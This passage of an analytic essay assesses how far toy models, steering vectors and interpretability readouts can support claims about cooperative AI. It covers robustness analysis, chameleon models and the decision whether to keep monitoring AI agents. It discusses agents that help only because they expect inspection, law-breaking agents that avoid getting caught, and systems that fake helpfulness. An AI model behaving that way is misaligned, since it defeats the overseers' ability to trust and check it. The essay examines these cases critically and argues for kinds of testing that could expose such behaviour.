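A direction that passed all these tests would be a good measurement, but the equation also makes a claim about how the measured value changes. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, ran a test of roughly this kind, with personas instead of cooperation. They showed Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of answers in character, for instance as a narcissist, and also steered it towards the persona. In their model, examples and steering add up on the scale of log-odds. In simplified form,

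$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + sm + kN^{1-\alpha},$$

where $p$ is the probability of answering in character, $m$ is the steering strength, $N$ is the number of examples, and the other letters are constants estimated from data. For example, if $b = -4$, $s = 2$, $k = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the model needs 64 examples to reach 50% without steering but only 16 at $m = 1$. The predictions for steering strengths that the researchers had left out of the fitting had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

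So an equation can predict very well how behaviour responds to a change in activations. But the researchers chose $m$ and $N$ themselves, and the network's weights never changed. Testing a growth or replicator equation inside a network would require measuring the readout in successive versions of a model, estimating the constants from the early versions and then predicting the later ones. For the replicator equation, researchers could check whether the readout follows the log-odds of cooperation, which should rise at a rate equal to the payoff gap.

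Even before such a test, the Love Equation has a problem with negative readings, because $E$ never changes sign under it. Readings along a direction can have either sign, and in Sun and Zhang's model the altruism reading was negative by default. If $E$ starts at a reading of −1 and $C$ exceeds $D$, $E$ falls to −2 and then −4, so the system becomes less altruistic. The further $C$ exceeds $D$, the faster this happens. Adding a constant would make the readings positive, but whether their growth looked exponential would then depend on the constant.

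### Whether the internal explanation is unique

Two incompatible accounts of a network might also pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits (parts of the network) that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logical steps. Larger networks had more explanations, while training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number.

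Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for its variables in a network's activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm can be matched to any network if the map between activations and variables can be arbitrarily complicated. In an experiment, the researchers got a perfect fit between an algorithm for a grammatical task and language models with random weights. With a flexible enough map, somebody could probably find "cooperation" in a network that had learned nothing.

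Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but reply that a network can implement an algorithm in this minimal sense without the algorithm explaining much. They think a good explanation should predict what the network does with new inputs, and a contrived map is unlikely to help. Restricting the search to simple maps, such as linear ones, can be a sensible way to find explanations that generalize. One of Sutter and colleagues' own results supports this, because simpler maps were enough for a perfect fit as training progressed. The complexity of the map required is therefore informative about what a network has learned.

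Circuits that differ in structure may also work in much the same way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 sequence-copying circuits from five language models. The circuits' structure varied with how common the words in the prompts were. But connections found with words of one frequency also worked for the others, and a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), by contrast, reports circuits that were not functionally interchangeable, so researchers have to check this in each case.

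Steering vectors are ambiguous for a simpler reason. If the outputs depended only on the first of two activations, steering by $(1, 0)$ and by $(1, 5)$ would have exactly the same effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) generalizes this argument and tests it on five traits, including politeness and agreeableness. Two methods of extracting a vector often gave very different directions with similar effects. For positive or negative sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, the two vectors were more than 120 degrees apart. But the test compared the two steered outputs with each other, so two vectors that both did very little would also have counted as having similar effects.

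Méloux and colleagues discuss the view that uniqueness doesn't matter as long as an explanation helps people to predict and control the network. That is reasonable for a developer who only wants an agent to share more, but less so if the vector is supposed to measure $C$. In the example with two activations, the vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 5)$ steer equally well, but their readings have opposite signs when the network is in the state $(2, -1)$: the first gives 2 and the second gives $2 - 5 = -3$.

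### Models that need no internal counterpart

A defender of these equations could reasonably say that a model of behaviour doesn't have to describe anything inside the system. The forecasts in the value-dynamics experiment were fairly accurate even though nobody had looked for a gambling direction in the activations. Rand's threshold for cooperation on a ring also predicted what people did, whether or not they copy their neighbours.

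This defence works for claims about how often systems will do observable things under conditions similar to those already measured. One example is the prediction that fewer agents will break contracts in a marketplace that excludes those caught doing so. Supporting this prediction requires a definition of a broken contract, good data and a successful forecast, but not a probe of the network's internals. The same applies to claims about which AI agents customers will adopt, as long as customers respond only to what the agents do.

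It doesn't support the claim that training has given a system empathy, the claim that $E$ measures how much the system cares, or Miller's claim that an audited AI becomes intrinsically motivated to cooperate. An agent that helps people because it values them and one that helps because it expects an inspection can produce identical logs for years. They differ in what they would do if they expected no inspection, which is what people most want to know about a very capable system. To tell them apart, a developer needs tests that the agent can't distinguish from real use, or a readout that has passed the first four requirements in situations where the two agents would behave differently.

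## Deciding what the model can be used to argue

Few models of cooperative AI would pass every check so far, but a model that fails some of them can still support a modest claim. Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, describes several ways to use a theoretical result in biology. One can take it as a claim about a particular case, about what happens if nothing else interferes, or about the direction in which a process pushes, without predicting the outcome.

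Dan Hendrycks's story of the company that tells its AI agent not to get caught breaking the law can support all three kinds of claim. The weakest is that competition favours such agents wherever enforcement is weak. A stronger one is that they will take over if nothing stops them, and the strongest is that they will in fact take over. Boudry and Friederich reply that customers, regulators and courts made aviation safer. This is a good objection to the strongest claim, but it doesn't refute the weakest, which is itself a reason to improve enforcement.

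### When several models agree

Robustness analysis goes back to an essay by the same biologist, *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), in which Levins argued that modellers can't maximize generality, realism and precision at once. He preferred to give up precision and predict only that a quantity rises or exceeds another. But even flexible models contain artificial assumptions, and it is often unclear whether a result depends on them. Levins therefore advised studying the same problem with several models that simplify it differently but share one biological assumption. If the models agree despite these differences, the result is a robust theorem.

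The standard example concerns predators and their prey. If $V$ is the number of prey and $P$ the number of predators, the simplest model is

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = rV - aVP, \qquad \frac{dP}{dt} = baVP - mP.$$

Prey multiply at the rate $r$ and predators die at the rate $m$. $a$ measures how easily predators catch prey, and $b$ is how many new predators each catch supports. Setting both rates of change to zero gives the average number of predators, $P = r/a$, and of prey, $V = m/(ab)$. A pesticide that harms both species lowers $r$ and raises $m$, leaving fewer predators but more prey. With $r = 1$, $a = 0.1$ and $b = m = 0.5$, there are 10 of each on average. If the pesticide changes $r$ to 0.8 and $m$ to 0.7, the averages become 8 predators and 14 prey.

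*Robustness Analysis* (Weisberg 2005) tests this result in more complicated models. One of them multiplies $rV$ by $1 - V/K$, so that crowding slows the growth of the prey. With $K = 100$, the same pesticide lowers the average number of predators from 9 to about 6.9 and raises the average number of prey from 10 to 14, so the result still holds. The simplest model also predicts that the two populations will rise and fall in regular cycles forever, but that prediction fails if crowding slows the prey's growth at all.

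Levins also gave an example of a fragile result. From the equation $dx/dt = rx(K-x)/K$, where $x$ is population size and $K$ is the number the environment can support, one can derive that species with a higher growth rate $r$ have smaller populations on average. Adding a loss to predators, $-px$, can reverse this. The population then settles at $K(1 - p/r)$, which increases with $r$. With $K = 100$ and $p = 0.1$, it settles at 50 when $r = 0.2$ and at 80 when $r = 0.5$.

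The same procedure works for cooperation. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperators fell from 90% to 10% in 4.4 time units under the replicator equation. Under the softmax gradient the same fall took 13.3 units, so only the direction is robust to this change. But the comparison has to vary the assumption that matters. Ten versions of Nowak and May's grid that had slightly different payoffs, but all updated every cell at the same instant, could have agreed perfectly without showing that the result depended on the timing of updates.

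### Whether agreement is evidence

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that robustness analysis looks like a way of confirming claims about the world without observing it. In Weisberg's reconstruction, they consider three situations. If we know that at least one of the models is true, any result that follows from all of them must also be true. If we know that all of them are false, or don't know whether any is true, their agreement is no evidence for the result. Modellers are nearly always in one of the last two situations. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, both learning rules predict that defectors win, but both calculations assume that cooperators are no more likely than defectors to get help. In a marketplace where customers avoid known cheats, cooperators are more likely to get help, so the agreement between the two rules isn't evidence that defectors would win there.

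Levins replied that a model is usually partly true, and that the aim is to find out what follows from the true part. Suppose several models share a core but differ in their other assumptions, and all of them imply the same result. If those other assumptions cover every possibility, the core implies the result by itself. If they cover only a wide range, one can reasonably claim that the core usually implies it, which Levins thought might be poor mathematics but good biology. Modelers still need observation to choose the core and, later, to test the predictions.

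Weisberg makes the reply more precise by treating a robust theorem as a conditional claim that, other things being equal, the result will follow if the common structure is present. Anyone applying the theorem still has to show that the real case has that structure and that nothing interferes. Confidence in the conditional itself comes from past experience that this kind of mathematics can represent this kind of system. Ecologists have a lot of such experience with animal populations, but people who write replicator equations for AI systems have very little, so they can't justify the same confidence by pointing to the ecologists' experience.

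Philosophers still disagree about whether agreement among models adds anything more. In *The epistemic value of independent lies*, Margherita Harris (2021) argues against the intuition that it would be a remarkable coincidence if many different models agreed on something false. That reasoning works for bathroom scales. If scales from several manufacturers all show 300 pounds, the best explanation is that the person weighs 300 pounds, because the weight causes the readings. But the outcome of a future competition between AI systems doesn't cause models to predict it, so even if the prediction is true, its truth doesn't explain why models with different false assumptions all lead to it.

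Lehtinen (2026) defends a more limited benefit in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*. Early predator models assumed that prey can't hide. When modellers let prey take cover, the pesticide result still followed, so they could rule out that assumption as the source of the result. This should make them more confident that the core is responsible. Lehtinen accepts that this added confidence is not empirical in itself, and that it bears on the real world only if there is separate evidence for the core.

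McLoone, Orzack and Sober (2025) object that defenders of robustness analysis update their beliefs on tautologies. Whether a set of assumptions implies a result is a matter of logic, so a perfect reasoner would already know it. Lehtinen answers that real modellers don't know all the consequences of their assumptions and can learn something by working them out. That seems right, and it explains why robustness analysis is worth doing. But this answer doesn't help someone whose core assumption about AI is unsupported, and the two sides hardly differ on this point.

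### Credible worlds and chameleons

In 2000, the economist Robert Sugden offered another account of how people learn from unrealistic models. He suggested that a good model describes a credible world, an invented one that could be real given what we know about how things work. We then reason from the invented world to the actual one, much as someone who has studied several cities might draw conclusions about another.

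Chassang's farming game does fairly well by Sugden's standard of credibility, apart from the constitutions that every farm can read, because AI agents could plausibly need trading partners and refuse to deal with some of them. The Love Equation is harder to judge because it contains no agents and no encounters. The weakness of the standard is that credibility depends on the reader. People who already expect machines to be kind will find different worlds credible from people who expect them to be ruthless.

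In *Chameleons*, Pfleiderer (2020), a finance professor at Stanford, calls a model a chameleon if its assumptions have only a dubious connection to the real world but people apply its conclusions there without enough criticism. Foss (2014), in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers*, quotes a passage in which Pfleiderer describes how this happens. Somebody takes a "bookshelf model", whose assumptions are not so unrealistic that readers would dismiss them at once, and presents its conclusion as policy advice. When critics question the assumptions, the model's defenders reply that it is only a theoretical exercise. Once the critics have gone, people present the conclusion as policy advice again.

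A company might tell its clients that they can stop monitoring their AI agents because cooperation is an attractor. When asked why cooperating should have a higher payoff than defecting, the company might answer that this is just a toy model. If the model is only a toy, the company has no basis for its advice. A model can become a chameleon without anyone acting in bad faith, because one person may make the claim and another defend it, as with the Love Equation.

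A model with doubtful assumptions becomes a chameleon when someone uses it to claim more than it can support. Mattsson concludes from the game between two models and a judge that training on human feedback is sensitive to biased judgements. This claim is about what can go wrong, so it doesn't depend on a measured level of bias. Citing the same game to certify a particular level of bias as safe would make it a chameleon.

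Pfleiderer also criticizes the excuses people use to defend chameleons, including the idea that one shouldn't judge a model by its assumptions. The economist Milton Friedman had argued that we should judge a model by its predictions instead. His argument has some force for models like Rand's threshold, which predicted behaviour reasonably well. But it requires predictions that somebody has tested, and a model's good record under familiar conditions is a poor guide to how well it will predict AI systems far more capable than today's. For those systems, we can often judge a model only by its assumptions.

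### What a simple model can settle

The best argument for toy models is that they catch mistakes in reasoning. In *Not Just a Theory*, Servedio, Brandvain and colleagues (2014) defend proof-of-concept models, which test whether the conclusion of a verbal argument follows from its assumptions. They think it is a misunderstanding to ask how to test such a model empirically, because the model is itself a test of the argument. We still need data to find out whether the assumptions hold in nature.

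W. D. Hamilton suggested that if animals stay near their birthplace, their neighbours will tend to be relatives, which can favour indiscriminate helping. Many biologists long assumed that staying close to home was enough for such helping to evolve, but in 1992 Peter Taylor used a simple model to show that it isn't. Neighbours who are relatives also compete for the same places, and in Taylor's model the harm from this competition exactly cancels the benefit of helping kin. Helping can still evolve, but only with further assumptions, for example about when the young leave home.

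The same mistake is easy to make about AI. Copies of one cooperative model may deal mostly with each other, so assortment is high and the condition $rb > c$ seems to hold. But suppose one copy helps another win a contract that would otherwise have gone to a third copy. The copies as a group gain nothing and lose the resources spent on helping. An argument from assortment therefore also has to show that the copies win business from outsiders.

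A simple model can also help researchers decide what to look for. Males of some fly species have eyes on long stalks, which females prefer. When experimenters bred males for shorter stalks, the males fathered fewer sons than expected. The researchers suspected a selfish gene on the X chromosome that biases inheritance in its own favour, and proposed that long stalks advertise a Y chromosome that resists it. According to Servedio and colleagues, a mathematical model showed that this couldn't explain the preference, because choosy females would do worse than other females. The preference could evolve if long stalks were associated with a harmless version of the X chromosome and the relevant genes lay close together. Later work found such a link.

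Servedio and colleagues distinguish critical assumptions, which are part of the hypothesis, from logistical ones, which only make the mathematics manageable. In one of their examples, random mating and an infinitely large population are logistical, but the corresponding assumptions in models of cooperation are often critical. Random mixing determines which strategy wins the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the stability of Chassang's norm enforcers depended on an infinite population. An assumption therefore isn't necessarily harmless just because other papers routinely make it.

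Paul Smaldino's 2017 essay *Models Are Stupid, and We Need More of Them* defends simple models on similar grounds. A verbal theory can be so vague that its supporters disagree without noticing, but to build even a crude model, they have to specify particular parts and relationships.

Adding detail doesn't always make a model more realistic, either. Levins points out that a model in which plants need "nutrients" is realistic, if vague. Replacing "nutrients" with zinc and magnesium adds detail but wrongly implies that plants don't need nitrogen. Likewise, splitting an AI agent's payoff into price and speed could make a model less realistic if customers mostly care about reliability.

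### The record of cooperation models

The philosopher Eckhart Arnold argues that the many simulations that followed Axelrod's tournaments have rarely explained any real case of cooperation. Modellers can nearly always find some settings under which cooperation evolves and others under which it doesn't. Unless someone measures the settings in a real population, each new simulation adds to the possibilities without showing which of them occurs.

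Arnold's criticism seems fair as a description of much of the field, but it doesn't show that cooperation models can't explain anything. Models of competition for mates predict the ratio of sons to daughters a mother should produce from the intensity of local competition. Researchers could vary that intensity, and they tested the prediction by letting spider mites evolve in the laboratory. In the yeast example from the beginning, the useful step was measuring how much glucose the producers keep.

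The problem may be worse for AI. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* says that games like the Prisoner's Dilemma illustrate cooperation problems well, but that toy experiments on current language models can't give robust evidence about advanced agents in real settings. It proposes studying specific properties of agents instead of simulating whole scenarios. Such studies would give modellers better parameters, but modellers would still have to show that a property measured in one setting stays the same in another.

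### Questions for a particular argument

Five questions summarize the criteria from these debates. A model meant only to show that something is possible needs good answers to just a few of them, while a model used to support a forecast or recommendation should have good answers to all five.

| Question | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| What would count against the model? | Its users can fit any outcome by adjusting a term afterwards |
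| Does it beat a simple baseline? | Assuming no change, or extending the recent trend, predicts just as well |
| Does a rival equation fit as well? | Another equation matches the same data but leads to a different conclusion |
| Does the recommendation need the numbers or only the direction? | It needs numbers that nobody has measured |
| What does acting on it cost if it is wrong? | The loss would be large, and the model is the only reason to think it won't happen |

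The regression version of Hamilton's rule fits every history, so no result could count against it. Users of the Love Equation could avoid this problem by naming in advance a result that would make them abandon it, such as a system that scored $C > D$ all year while an independent measure of its care for people declined.

To see why a baseline matters, suppose the share of cooperative agents in a marketplace is 60%, 62%, 64% and 66% in four successive months. A replicator equation with a constant payoff gap, fitted to these numbers, predicts about 68% for the next month. A straight line predicts the same, so a correct forecast would be no evidence for the equation. Twelve months after the last observation, the equation predicts about 84% and the line 90%. Testing forecasts that far ahead could distinguish the equation from the line, if the payoff gap stayed constant for that long.

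Equations that fit the same data can still give different predictions. The two growth curves, for example, were about 3% apart on day 5 but differed by a factor of almost 40 on day 100. Levins notes that bacteriologists use the plain growth equation to tell species apart, but only for the phase in which the bacteria are multiplying exponentially. Anyone who claims that empathy grows exponentially would need similar evidence that the system is in such a phase, and some idea of when it ends.

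Some recommendations drawn from a model depend on its parameter values, while others depend only on the direction of an effect. Lo and Zhao's model of domestication, in which people penalize AI systems they judge to be self-directed, yields both kinds. Whether a harsher penalty helps depends on the values. In their example, raising the penalty from 30% to 90% makes systems that fake helpfulness spread instead of systems that really help. The recommendation to make fewer mistakes about which systems are helpful depends only on direction, because fewer mistakes help those systems against both of their rivals, whatever the penalty. If the error rate falls from 10% to 5%, the helpful systems win even at a penalty of 90%, with a growth factor of 0.86 against 0.85 for the fakers. A developer who trusts the model's structure but none of its numbers can therefore still act on the recommendation to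 reduce mistakes.

The last question is how much is at stake. The blog post *Chameleon models* (mathbabe, 2014) qualifies Friedman's argument with the remark that "the larger the stakes, the more the assumptions matter". Suppose that monitoring a group of AI agents costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 50 units if the agents turn out to be uncooperative. Stopping the monitoring is worthwhile only if the chance that they are uncooperative is below 2%. A model that predicts cooperation therefore justifies stopping only if we are more than 98% sure that its prediction is right, whereas a 2% chance that another model's prediction of defection is right is enough to justify continuing.

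Adding a precaution with little downside requires much less confidence in a toy model than removing one does. This doesn't always favour the pessimist, because some precautions have large downsides or backfire, as the 90% penalty does. If monitoring reduced the payoff by 30 units instead of 1, the pessimistic model would have to be at least 60% likely to be right to justify it, and a payoff table with invented numbers can't provide that much confidence.
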